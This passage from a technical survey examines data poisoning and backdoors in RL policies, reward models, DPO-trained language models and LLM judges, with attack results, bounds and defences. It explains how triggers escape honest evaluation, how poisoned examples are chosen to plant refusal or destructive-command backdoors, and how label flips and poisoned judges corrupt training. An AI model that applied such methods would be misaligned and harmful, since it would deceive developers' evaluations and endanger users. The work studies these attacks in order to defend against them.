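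However, the evaluator's data have to be clean. In the two-state example, an evaluator that used the same altered file as the learner would give the bad policy a value of 10 and the good one a value of 0.

More bad policies would also reach the evaluator. Suppose one candidate in ten is normally worse than the current policy, and the test wrongly approves 5% of those. Of every 1,000 candidates, five bad ones pass. If poisoned training data make every candidate worse than the current policy, the same test approves 50.

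A poisoned policy can be worse than it should have been and still deserve approval. The attack on the first HalfCheetah file lowered the score from 91.0 to 76.2. If the policy already in use scored 70, an accurate evaluator would approve the poisoned one, and nobody would learn that a better policy had been available. A rival supplier might be just as satisfied if the policy were rejected. Rejecting a policy ruined by poisoned data would be correct, but it would leave the hospital with its current policy.

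An attacker who can choose any target policy could choose one with a backdoor. Even an uncorrupted evaluation would not detect the backdoor if its trigger never appeared during testing.

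## Experiments on backdoored policies that pass an honest evaluation

A backdoored policy can pass an honest evaluation if its trigger, the cue that sets off the harmful behaviour, does not appear. In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot whose average safety cost was 11.7 in ordinary episodes, under the limit of 25. The safety cost rose to 45.3 when the trigger, five vases in a certain pattern, was present. Other experiments have planted backdoors in policies that model whole trajectories and in language models.

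### Why the average hides the trigger

Let $V$ be the policy's value without the trigger, $p$ the share of episodes in which the trigger appears, and $L$ the return lost in each of those episodes. The policy's value in use is then

$$V-pL$$

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the trigger reduces the return by the full range, so $L=1$. An evaluator that runs the policy needs no importance weights, and its Hoeffding margin for 1,500 episodes at 95% confidence is 0.032. The last column of the table gives the number of episodes at which the margin equals the loss.

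| Share of episodes with the trigger | Fall in value | Chance that 1,500 episodes contain no trigger | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | almost 0 | 150 |
| 1% | 0.01 | almost 0 | 15,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 22% | 1.5 million |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 86% | 150 million |

These figures assume that the trigger appears as often in the evaluation as in later use. An attacker who controls the trigger can leave it out of the evaluation, and then no number of episodes will reveal the backdoor.

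An evaluation on recorded data can miss a backdoor even if the trigger appears in the data. If the backdoor calls for a dose that clinicians never gave in that situation, every record with the trigger has an importance weight near zero. Ordinary importance sampling then treats those episodes as having returns of about zero, and weighted importance sampling practically ignores them.

When $p$ is small, approving the policy may be correct by the usual standard, because its value falls below the current policy's value, $V_b$, only if $p$ exceeds $(V-V_b)/L$. In the two-hour insulin example, the new policy has a value of 0.6 and the current one 0.2. If a trigger reduced the new policy's return to zero, it would have to appear in more than two-thirds of episodes for the current policy to be better on average. But an attacker who wants to harm one patient needs to trigger the backdoor only once,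 and a rule based on average value does not protect that patient.

### Early backdoor attacks

*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojDRL (2019) as the first demonstration of a backdoor in deep reinforcement learning. TrojDRL used a small amount of poisoned data and altered rewards, and its trigger was a patch of pixels in the policy's view of a video game. BAFFLE (2024) adds trajectories from a deliberately bad policy to a fixed dataset, so the attacker only needs access to the data. SleeperNets (2024) interferes with the training process itself, for instance by changing rewards.

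### Breaking a safety limit on cue

PNAct attacks safe reinforcement learning, in which a policy must earn reward while keeping a separate cost below a limit. In the simulations, a robot must reach a goal without entering any of eight hazard areas. The trigger is five vases arranged in a cross. The vases normally stand in random places, so the attacker can set off the backdoor by moving them, without touching the robot's software or sensors.

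Guo and colleagues first trained two reference policies, a reckless one trained only to maximize reward and a careful one also trained to respect the limit. They then trained the backdoored policy to copy the reckless one when the vases formed a cross and the careful one otherwise, while pushing it away from the other policy's actions in each case. The vases formed a cross in one of every 5 to 25 training episodes. Each row below gives one trained policy's average results over 100 episodes.

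| Robot | Training episodes with the trigger | Cost without trigger | Cost with trigger | Reward without trigger | Reward with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 1 in 20 | 11.7 | 45.3 | 15.5 | 24.0 |
| Car | 1 in 10 | 16.3 | 41.9 | 18.0 | 24.7 |
| Ant | 1 in 15 | 17.0 | 27.3 | 25.5 | 32.6 |
| Point | 1 in 20 | 24.99 | 25.78 | 8.5 | 11.3 |
| Point | 1 in 25 | 20.0 | 20.9 | 9.1 | 6.9 |

The first four policies met both of the paper's criteria. Their cost was within the limit without the trigger and above it with the trigger, and the trigger did not reduce their reward. Across all combinations of robot, training algorithm and trigger frequency, 40 of 45 policies met the criteria. In four of the five failures, the trigger appeared in only one training episode in 25.

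The criteria don't account for sampling error, so the fourth row counts as a success even though its two costs are practically the same. A stricter evaluator might require the 95% upper confidence bound on average cost to be at most 25. About half of the 40 policies would pass that test if the spreads reported in the paper are standard deviations, which seems likely.

Some backdoored policies looked safer than clean ones. One of the careful reference policies for the point robot had an average cost of 28.2, while the five backdoored policies trained from it had ordinary costs between 11.7 and 24.9. An evaluator who applied the limit to these averages would have rejected the clean policy and approved all five backdoored ones. The cross barely changed the costs of most of the careful reference policies, so the cross itself does not explain the higher costs.

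For the policy in the first row, the trigger adds 33.6 to the cost of an episode. The average cost over all episodes would reach 25 only if the trigger appeared in about 40% of them. Monitoring the reward after deployment would not help either, because the reward usually rises when the robot takes risks.

Guo and colleagues call their approach "non-poisoning". The attacker trains the policy and gives it to the user. The experiments show that a backdoored policy can pass an honest safety test, but they do not show that someone who could only alter records could produce one.

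### Changing a finished policy with 0.3% of the trajectories

*TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) attacked policies that work much like language models. Such a policy reads a sequence of recent situations and actions, along with the return it still has to achieve, and predicts the next action. It learns by imitating recorded actions. Altering the rewards for the attacker's action during backdoor training hardly changed the results, so attacks that work by altering rewards may be much less effective against these policies.

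The attacker trains a finished policy a little further on trajectories equal to 0.3% of the data, without needing the original training set. The trigger adds fixed amounts to three of the measurements that describe the situation. The policy learns to take one chosen action when the trigger is present and to behave as before when it is absent.

Dai and colleagues tested three model designs on six simulated tasks. They inserted the trigger at one step of each test episode and counted the attack as successful if every part of the policy's action was close to the target. The table also gives ordinary performance as a share of the clean policy's. The first four rows are for the Decision Transformer design.

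| Attack and task | Attack success rate | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|
| TrojanTO, HalfCheetah (running) | 100% | 98% |
| TrojanTO, Walker (walking) | 99% | 93% |
| TrojanTO, Hopper (hopping) | 36% | 88% |
| TrojanTO, Kitchen (moving objects) | 97% | 46% |
| TrojanTO, average of all designs and tasks | 71.9% | 91.4% |
| BAFFLE, average of all designs and tasks | 36.9% | 79.2% |

In the kitchen task, the attack almost always worked, but the policy lost more than half of its ordinary performance, so an honest evaluation would probably have rejected it. The HalfCheetah policy would have been very hard to tell from a clean one. On average, policies kept 91.4% of their ordinary performance. With that 8.6% loss, a new policy would still pass if it had been 20% better than the current one before the loss, but not if it had been only 5% better.

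BAFFLE had a lower success rate despite poisoning far more of the data, 10% of the trajectories. The comparison is not quite fair to BAFFLE, because its attacker can only add records before training, while TrojanTO's can change the policy directly. Success also depended on the target action. In a separate test on Walker, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time with target actions at the limits of the robot's range, but only 11% of the time with one in the middle.

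The success rate measures how often the policy takes the attacker's action, not how much return is lost as a result, so the study gives no direct figure for $L$. One wrong movement might make a robot fall, or the robot might recover at the next step.

### Language models trained with an honest checker

Developers often use verifiable rewards to train language models on mathematics and programming. A program checks whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. Poisoned preference data cannot corrupt the score, because no reward model assigns it.

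In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) added 200 poisoned examples to the training data, about 2% of the total, without changing the checker. In these examples, the responses that earn the reward for a correct answer also tend to comply with a harmful request. The checker scores the answer correctly, and training reinforces the harmful compliance along with the correct answer.

They tested five models on three kinds of task. With the trigger present, models trained on clean data gave harmful responses about 15% of the time on average, and those trained on the poisoned data about 69%. (These averages come from the paper's table of results. The text describes the increase as 73%, which does not match a difference of about 54 percentage points.) The results for a model with seven billion parameters, trained on mathematics, show how little an ordinary test would reveal:

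| Measure | Clean training data | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Safety score without the trigger | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Harmful responses with the trigger | 15.6% | 67.1% |

A developer who compared the two models on the first two measures would have no reason to prefer the clean one. The trigger also has some effect without poisoning. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the original model's rate of harmful responses from 2% to 18%, compared with 59% for the poisoned model. Most of the effect therefore comes from the poisoned training.

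Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, is an easier way to plant a backdoor, and about 50 examples were enough in the same study. But it left more evidence. Fine-tuning on 200 examples reduced a smaller model's ordinary safety score from 33.6 to 25.5, while the attack through verifiable rewards reduced it only to 32.1. However, the trigger for the verifiable-rewards attack is a long set of instructions, which Guo, Shi and colleagues acknowledge makes it easier to detect.

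### Detecting and removing backdoors

One way to defend a policy is to filter its inputs. Bharti and colleagues proposed in 2022 to keep only the parts of an observation that vary in clean data. If $\mu$ is the average clean observation and the columns of $U$ are the main directions in which clean observations vary, the policy receives

$$\hat s=\mu+UU^{\top}(s-\mu)$$

instead of the original observation $s$. A trigger that adds $\Delta$ to the observation adds $UU^{\top}\Delta$ after filtering. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the idea to control programs for mobile networks, notes that the filter removes the trigger completely only if this term is zero. The trigger must therefore lie entirely outside the directions of normal variation.

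An attacker can evade the filter by choosing a trigger that resembles ordinary observations. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) did this in the video game Breakout. The vases in PNAct might also evade the filter, since they are ordinary objects. The filter can also discard information the policy needs. Against TrojanTO, it cut the attack success rate from 100% to at most 33%, but left the policy with 1–16% of its ordinary performance.

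Other defences, such as *PolicyCleanse* (2022) and *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), search for the trigger by looking for sequences of opponent moves that make the policy perform badly. This assumes that the trigger reduces the reward, but in PNAct the reward usually goes up. Searching for unusually high cost would suit PNAct better, but the defender would have to know which harm to look for.

Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, instead monitor the policy while it runs. Their method learns normal behaviour from 20,000 episodes in a clean environment, then scores how unusual each new step is. A triggered step scored higher than a normal one about 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method also worked on hard-coded backdoors, in which the attacker attaches a second, harmful policy that takes over when the trigger appears, while PolicyCleanse did no better than chance on them.

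That accuracy would still produce many false alarms if triggers were rare. Against a recent attack on a policy that plays Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10% of normal ones. If one step in 1,000 contained the trigger, 100,000 steps would produce about 75 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones. The clean episodes are also hard to obtain outside a simulator. GLUCOSE's developers had none because they had not used the policy to treat patients.

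An evaluator would benefit most from a test that works without the trigger. Yu and colleagues report that, even in ordinary situations, backdoored policies choose actions with slightly different probabilities from clean policies, and their method looks for those differences. It needs reference figures from clean runs, and their threshold would flag about 5% of those runs. Hard-coded backdoors are a counterexample to their claim that the differences are inevitable, because without the trigger such a policy is identical to the clean policy, so no test of its ordinary behaviour can expose it. The claim is more plausible for backdoors learned by a single network from poisoned data.

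Further training on clean data was the most effective of the five defences that Dai and colleagues tried. In HalfCheetah, training on ten clean trajectories reduced the attack success rate to near zero and largely preserved ordinary performance, although the policy's response to the trigger remained close to the attacker's action. The defender does not need to know the trigger, but needs a set of clean trajectories and permission to change the policy. Defences were less effective for language models trained with verifiable rewards. Two defences designed for backdoors reduced the rate of harmful responses from 69% to 57% and 61%. When the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning, the same defences reduced the rate from 79% to 29% and 24%.

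### Choosing which examples to poison

Studies of backdoors usually report how many poisoned examples the attacker used, and often pick those examples at random. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) changed only which examples they poisoned, keeping the model, clean data, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples the same. Across three backdoors in an eight-billion-parameter language model, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

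Their search method, SAILS, trains a small model to predict how well a set of poisoned examples will work, using results from several hundred trial attacks. It then scores a very large number of possible sets and runs real trials only on the most promising ones. The team trained the predictor on smaller, cheaper runs and used it to choose sets for full-scale fine-tuning:

| Target behaviour | Poisoned examples | Average success, random sets | Success, selected set |
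|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse ordinary requests | 9 | 20% | 80% |
| Output a destructive command | 9 | 29% | 69% |
| Agree to harmful requests | 5 | 34% | 58% |

Scoring examples individually misses how they work together. In a smaller version of the refusal task, a set built step by step had a success rate of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Four copies of the most effective single example had no effect.

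The search requires the attacker to imitate the victim's training hundreds of times, which Muhamed and colleagues estimate would cost roughly $75 to $150 in computing. An attacker who does not know the victim's model loses some of the advantage. Sets chosen for one model beat the best of ten random sets on six of nine other models for two of the behaviours, and on four of nine for the destructive command. Muhamed and colleagues experimented only with supervised fine-tuning and did not test the selected sets against active defences.

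Selecting the most effective examples also strengthened backdoors planted through verifiable rewards. Without this step, the poisoned model's rate of harmful responses on one test fell from 59% to 43%. A defence that stops randomly chosen poison may therefore fail against an attacker who poisons the same amount of data but chooses it more carefully. The voting method of Wu and colleagues avoids this problem because its certificate covers every possible choice of records up to its limit. But it protects only the training data, so it would not stop an attacker who alters the finished policy, as in TrojanTO.

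## Experiments on reward models trained on poisoned preferences

False preference labels can corrupt a policy and its evaluator together, because a reward model both evaluates the policy and supplies its training rewards. In 2024 experiments, researchers changed a language model's output by adding poisoned comparisons equal to 1–5% of the original data. Most later theoretical research concerns small models and covers how many labels an attacker needs, whether learning a reward model first is safer than training the policy directly on the preferences, and how a learner can limit the damage.

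### How comparisons become scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links scores to preferences. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$\Pr(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible.

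Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 70 prefer A, the better one. The best-fitting reward gap between them is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If an attacker flips 21 of those 70 labels, the count becomes 49 to 51, the gap falls to −0.04, and B ranks first. An attacker who could only add comparisons would need 41, because each addition changes the difference between the counts by one, while each flip changes it by two. Random errors do much less harm. If each label had a 21% chance of being flipped, about 62 of the 100 labels would still favour A, and the gap would shrink to 0.47 without changing sign.

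Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains a policy to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\mu$, which is usually the model as it was before this stage. The strength of the penalty is $\beta$. The policy that best balances the two gives each answer a probability proportional to

$$\mu(a\mid s)\,e^{\,r(s,a)/\beta}$$

The table follows the example through both stages, for a reference policy that gives A and B equal probability and a $\beta$ of 0.1.

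| Labels flipped | Labels for A | Score gap | Probability that the policy gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0.85 | 99.98% |
| 10 | 60 | 0.41 | 98.3% |
| 20 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| 21 | 49 | −0.04 | 40% |
| 30 | 40 | −0.41 | 1.7% |

The first ten flips halve the gap but hardly change the policy, and the next twenty reverse its behaviour almost completely. A developer who watched only the policy's answers would probably miss the first ten.

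After 30 flips, the same reward model scores B above A, so it also scores the poisoned policy, which nearly always gives B, above the policy that the honest labels would have produced. A developer who used it to choose between the two policies would falsely approve the poisoned one and falsely reject the other. A second reward model, trained on separate, clean comparisons, would rank them correctly.

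### The first attacks

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added poisoned comparisons to two widely used preference datasets to make the trained language model mention a chosen entity, such as a company, favourably or unfavourably. Additions of 1–5% were enough for the effect to last through RLHF, so the false preferences changed both the reward model and the final policy.

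*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) studied an attacker who flips preference labels to promote or demote a particular outcome. The experiments covered simulated control tasks, recommendations and answers to text prompts. In the most extreme case, the attack always succeeded after flipping 0.3% of the labels. Simple methods that flip the labels of the comparisons closest to the target often did as well as methods that calculate each label's effect. Several defences designed for other kinds of poisoning gave limited protection.

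These shares are far below the 21% in the worked example, where every comparison involves the same two answers. In a real dataset, only a few comparisons may concern a given company or topic, and an attacker interested only in that subject has to outweigh only those comparisons. The share of the whole dataset that an attacker must poison is therefore a poor guide to how hard the attack is.

### Training the policy directly on preferences

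Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. The formula for the best RLHF policy also works in reverse, since a policy's probabilities reveal the score gaps that would have produced them:

$$r(s,a)-r(s,a')=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a'\mid s)}{\mu(a'\mid s)}$$

DPO substitutes the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. In the 100-comparison example, it produces exactly the policies in the table, before and after the attack. DPO is still vulnerable without a reward model because the policy learns from the same false labels.

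The two methods can differ when the learner cannot fit every comparison separately. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, analysed that case. They represent each answer by a fixed list of numbers, its features. The reward model multiplies the features by a list of weights $\omega$ and adds up the results. The policy is log-linear, which means that an answer's probability is proportional to

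$$e^{\,\theta\cdot\psi(s,a)}$$

where $\psi(s,a)$ is the list of features and $\theta$ the policy's own weights. Both learners also pay a penalty for large weights. In RLHF it is $\lambda/2$ times the squared length of $\omega$, and in DPO $\lambda/2$ times the squared distance between $\theta$ and the reference policy's weights $\theta_\mu$.

### How many comparisons an attacker must add

The attacker in this analysis knows the learner, the reference policy and the existing data, and can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features. The attacker tries to bring the learner close to a chosen target policy by adding as few comparisons as possible.

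The simplest case has no genuine data. Let $z_i$ be the difference in features between the preferred and rejected answers in comparison $i$, and let $x_i=\omega\cdot z_i$ be the resulting score gap. When training ends, the pull of the comparisons exactly balances the penalty, which implies

$$\sum_i\frac{x_i}{1+e^{x_i}}=\lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2$$

Each term on the left is at most about 0.278, which it reaches when the gap is 1.28. A comparison with a much larger gap adds little because the model already predicts it almost perfectly, and one with a much smaller gap adds little because the two answers hardly differ. To teach a reward with weights $\omega^\dagger$, the attacker therefore needs about

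$$\frac{\lambda\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2}{0.278}$$

comparisons. With $\lambda=1$, a list of weights of length 5 takes 90 of them and one of length 10 takes 360. The cheapest attack repeats one ideal comparison every time. A search for duplicates would catch exact copies, but only the features matter, so the attacker could vary the wording.

For DPO the same argument gives the same formula, with the distance from the target to the reference policy, $\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\rVert$, in place of $\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert$.

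Genuine data complicate the count. For RLHF with one decision per comparison and $\bar n$ genuine comparisons, Nika and colleagues prove that the attacker needs at most

$$\frac{\lambda\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2+2\bar n\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert}{0.278}$$

additions. With 10,000 genuine comparisons and weights of length 5, that is about 359,000. This number is always enough, but the attacker may need far fewer, and needs none if the honest data already lead to the target. For DPO they also prove a minimum. If $\epsilon'$ is the tolerance around the target, the attacker needs at least about

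$$\frac{\lambda\big(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\big)^2}{0.278}-\bar n$$

### Whether DPO is harder to poison

Dividing the minimum for DPO by the maximum for RLHF gives a lower limit on how much harder DPO is to attack. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the target gets further from the reference policy, because DPO tends more strongly to stay near its reference.

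The result tells us nothing when the minimum for DPO is negative. With $\lambda=1$ and 10,000 genuine comparisons, the theorem applies only if the target is more than about 53 units from the reference. Nika and colleagues do not consider this restrictive, because an attacker usually wants a policy very different from the reference. But the required distance grows with the square root of the number of genuine comparisons, so with a million it would be about 530.

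The comparison also depends on how the two penalties are scaled. Suppose both learners use the same features. The weights that lead RLHF to the target are then

$$\omega^\dagger=\beta\,(\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu)$$

so a more distant target also makes RLHF harder to attack, and the ratio in the theorem can never exceed $1/\beta^2$. That allows DPO an advantage of up to 100 times when $\beta$ is 0.1, but none when $\beta$ is 1. With the same $\lambda$, DPO's penalty is in effect $1/\beta^2$ times as strong. If a developer set DPO's $\lambda$ to $\beta^2$ times RLHF's, both methods would learn the same policy from any set of comparisons, poisoned or clean. Under these assumptions, the apparent difference in security comes from the strength of a penalty that the developer chooses.

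Experiments on language models, however, suggest that DPO is easier to poison than RLHF. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO? Maybe More So Than You Think* (2025) planted backdoors in models with about seven billion parameters by poisoning 0.5% of the data used for DPO, whereas earlier backdoor attacks on RLHF had needed at least 4%. Part of this difference probably comes from choosing influential examples to poison, which also strengthened the backdoors of Muhamed and colleagues. The theorem and the experiment address different questions, since a policy with a backdoor can stay close to the reference on almost every prompt. Neither establishes that DPO or RLHF is safer in general.

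### What one flipped label does

Nika and colleagues ran no experiments and left label flips to future work. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) studied label flips for DPO with log-linear policies in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. They cite Nika and colleagues' analysis as showing that an attacker must add a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the dataset. This overstates the result, which gives the proportional figure as a maximum.

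Training follows the gradient, which measures how the fitting error changes with each weight. Suppose the current policy implies a probability $p$ for a recorded preference. That comparison pulls the weights toward the preferred answer with a strength proportional to $1-p$. If someone flips the label, it pulls them the other way with a strength proportional to $p$. The total change is $p+(1-p)$, which is 1 whatever $p$ is. Flipping a label therefore shifts the gradient by

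$$v=\beta\,\big(\psi(s,a)-\psi(s,a')\big)$$

where $a$ is the answer that the original label preferred. The shift is the same at the start of training as at the end, so an attacker can calculate it without running any training.

This turns the attack into a selection problem. The attacker chooses target weights $\theta^\dagger$ and calculates the gradient $g^\dagger$ of the honest data at that point. Training will stop there if the attacker finds a set of labels whose shifts cancel the gradient:

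$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{flipped}}v_i=-g^\dagger$$

In the 100-comparison example, with $\beta=1$, a feature difference of 1 and no penalty, the gradient is $100p-70$, where $p$ is the probability of preferring A. An attacker who wants $p$ to be 0.49 has to cancel a gradient of −21. Each flipped label adds 1 to the gradient, so the attack takes 21 flips, the same number as before.

With many features, choosing which labels to flip is much harder, and intractable in general, because the shifts point in different directions and the attacker can use each label only once. Yang and colleagues propose two approximate methods. One treats the problem as a search for the nearest point on a grid in a high-dimensional space, with a penalty that discourages flipping the same label more than once. The other, a greedy method called BMP-A, repeatedly picks the label whose shift lines up best with what remains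 of the gradient and subtracts that shift. As written, the rule scores a shift in exactly the wrong direction as highly as one in the right direction, so it may waste some flips.

### Proofs that an attack is impossible

Each feature vector has norm at most 1, so flipping one label causes a fixed shift of norm at most $2\beta$. An attacker must therefore flip at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ labels to reach the target exactly.

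A tighter limit takes account of direction. Let $B$ be the length of the longest shift and $c$ the greatest similarity between the directions of any two, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel or opposite. Then $K$ flips cannot reach the target if

$$\lVert g^\dagger\rVert^2>B^2\big(K+c\,K(K-1)\big)$$

With $B=2$ and $c=0.2$, ten flips can cancel a gradient of at most about 10.6, whereas ten parallel shifts could cancel 20. If the gradient at the target is larger than 10.6, no search method can find ten flips that work.

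Such a certificate covers one target, so a developer worried about several kinds of behaviour has to calculate a separate certificate for each. The calculation also uses the gradient of the honest labels, so it can help a developer decide how well to protect a trusted dataset, but it cannot show whether someone has already altered a dataset.

Yang and colleagues tested their search methods on problems with a known solution. They flipped a random set of labels, took the resulting gradient shift as the target and checked whether the methods could find the same set. On 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset taken from Reddit, both methods found all seven flipped labels and flagged no others. The greedy method took about 0.0001 seconds and the grid method 0.7.

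Retraining on those labels moved the policy 0.224 from the clean one. If this distance is the total change in probabilities averaged over prompts, as Nika and colleagues define it, then flipping 14% of the labels moved about 11% of the probability. These results show that an attacker can quickly find a good set of flips where one exists, but not how often one exists for a policy the attacker would want. Fifty labels allow about $10^{15}$ combinations of flips, which is very few in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

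### Dropping the least likely comparisons

A defender usually does not know which labels are false. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2026, first released in 2024), Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues let the attacker completely rewrite a share $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons, including the trajectories that people compared. Their learner fits a reward model, drops the share $\varepsilon$ of comparisons to which the model assigns the lowest likelihood, and repeats both steps until the result settles. The more general versions of the method then treat the reward as uncertain. They use reinforcement learning methods that tolerate some false records to look for a policy that does well even under unfavourable rewards consistent with the data.

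The first step can help or harm. If the attacker in the 100-comparison example flips only five labels, A leads 65 to 35 and the gap falls from 0.85 to 0.62. Dropping the five least likely labels removes five votes for B and raises the gap to 0.77. But after 21 flips, B leads 51 to 49, and the 21 least likely labels are votes for A. Dropping them widens B's lead to 51 to 28. The defence assumes that the honest labels still determine the overall pattern.

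In the proofs, this assumption is about coverage, or how well the recorded trajectories represent all the situations that matter. If the trajectories vary enough in every direction of the feature space, the loss in value is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$. Under a weaker condition, the loss grows with the fourth root of $\varepsilon$, and an additional condition improves this to the square root. For 1% corruption, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, its fourth root is 0.32 and its square root is 0.1.

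The other factors are much larger. Under the square-root result, Mandal and colleagues limit the loss to a constant times

$$\nu\,H^2d^{3/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $d$ the number of features and $\nu$ a measure of coverage. With ten steps, ten features, $\nu=1$ and 1% corruption, this expression is 316, although no two policies in such a task could differ by more than about 63. The fourth-root result needs a number of comparisons on the order of three trillion for the same task. Neither result could support an approval decision. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid-world and say that tests on language models would be interesting but challenging.

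### Dropping the most influential comparisons

Yang, Xu and Lai, who developed the label-flip attack, have since proposed a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026). Flipping a label reverses the direction of the feature difference but leaves its length the same, so a defender can calculate how much each label could shift the gradient, even from a dataset with flipped labels. Their first method, Trim-K, removes the $K$ comparisons with the largest possible shifts, whether or not their labels are false. The second, Soft-Trim-K, keeps them but gives them less weight.

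A log-linear policy was trained on 160,000 comparisons from the Reddit dataset, and 48,000 labels (30%) were flipped. The paper describes this as a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common such attacks are. The measure of damage is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean DPO policy and the new one, over 100 possible answers to each prompt. It is zero when the policies are identical. The last row includes the penalty for moving away from the reference policy in all three methods.

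| Training data | DPO | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 most influential labels flipped | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| No labels flipped, defender expects 48,000 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 48,000 labels chosen by BMP-A, with penalty | 0.1296 | 0.1176 | 0.1232 |

Trim-K's best result is less impressive than it looks, because the attack in the first row flipped exactly the comparisons that Trim-K removes, leaving only clean data. Trim-K therefore has the same figure in the first two rows. The attack had no effect, and the 0.018 is due entirely to discarding 30% of the data.

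BMP-A is a fairer test, and trimming reduced the divergence under it by only 9.3%. An attacker who knew about the defence could weaken it further by flipping only labels that Trim-K would keep, but none of the attacks in this main experiment did so.

The mathematical guarantee does not settle the matter either. Let $s_{(j)}$ be the length of the $j$-th largest possible shift and $N$ the number of comparisons. Without any defence, $K$ flips can move the average gradient by at most

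$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}$$

Yang and colleagues' explicit limit for Trim-K contains this same sum plus two terms that account for the discarded data and for false labels among the remaining comparisons. It is therefore never smaller than the limit for ordinary DPO. Trimming may still help in practice, as it did here, but the explicit limit does not prove that it will. Yang and colleagues note that their results do not rank the defences.

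The defender also has to choose $K$. The guarantee no longer applies if $K$ is below the true number of flips, and the learner loses useful data if $K$ is too high. In tests on three datasets, the versions with a penalty outperformed ordinary DPO when the attacker flipped 20–30% of the labels. With smaller attacks, the defence could change the policy more than the attack did. *Best-of-Venom* needed additions of only 1–5%, so this defence may be least useful against attacks of the size that researchers first demonstrated.

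### Fixed features and large language models

The analyses of DPO all assume log-linear policies with fixed features. In practice, this means running each answer through an already trained language model, recording the model's internal representation of the text, and training one set of weights on those representations. The policy in the Trim-K experiment had 384 weights. Developers who train a large language model on preferences usually change its internal layers too, so the features change during training.

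Yang and colleagues show that flipping a label in that case still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, but the amount depends on the model's current parameters. An attacker can calculate the shifts at the target and choose flips that cancel the gradient there, but this requires a separate calculation through the whole network for every comparison. Training might still stop somewhere else, because a large network can have many points where the gradient is zero. A nearly cancelled gradient also no longer guarantees a policy close to the target.

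The impossibility certificates still hold, but only in a weak form. If no set of $K$ flips can cancel the gradient at a particular setting of the parameters, then training to convergence cannot end at exactly that setting. But the certificate excludes only that one setting, and a large network can usually produce the same harmful behaviour with many others.

In RLHF, the fixed shift also holds in the reward model if its features are fixed. The effect on the policy then depends on the second stage, including the training algorithm and the strength of the reference penalty. Mandal and colleagues' more general methods require the value of the best policy to be a convex function of the reward weights, which holds in their linear setting but may fail for a neural reward model.

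The attacks do not depend on any of these assumptions. *Best-of-Venom* poisoned full language models without a formula for the effect of each label. The published guarantees against poisoned preferences, however, still apply only to models with fixed features.

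## Experiments on poisoned language-model judges and benchmarks

Three laboratory studies show that an attacker can poison the judges and benchmarks that developers use to compare language models. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on partly poisoned ratings. The poisoned judge gave an average of 4.9 out of 5 to a model whose answers an unpoisoned judge rated at 1.6. The other two studies, from September and October 2026, used poisoned benchmarks to plant harmful behaviour in the systems that developers were trying to improve.

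### Training a judge to reward a cue

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 863 works on language-model judges and selected 45 for detailed study. Some of the attacks it covers are evasion attacks, which do not alter the judge. Tong and colleagues planted a backdoor in the judge itself.

The judge was a seven-billion-parameter model trained on examples that each contained an instruction, an answer, a scoring guide, written feedback and a score from 1 to 5. The researchers poisoned 10% of these examples with one of three cues: an out-of-place word, a writing style or a type of sentence structure. They also trained a second model, the candidate, to include the cue in every answer. The judge then scored the candidate's answers to 80 prompts.

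The backdoor has no effect on answers without the cue, so the attacker has to control the candidate model's outputs as well as the judge's training data. A supplier that submits its own model for approval already controls those outputs.

Tong and colleagues compared three levels of access to the judge's training data:

- **Minimal.** The attacker posts text on the web in the hope that someone will collect it for training, but cannot choose the scores. The team simulated this by adding the cue to answers that already had the top score.
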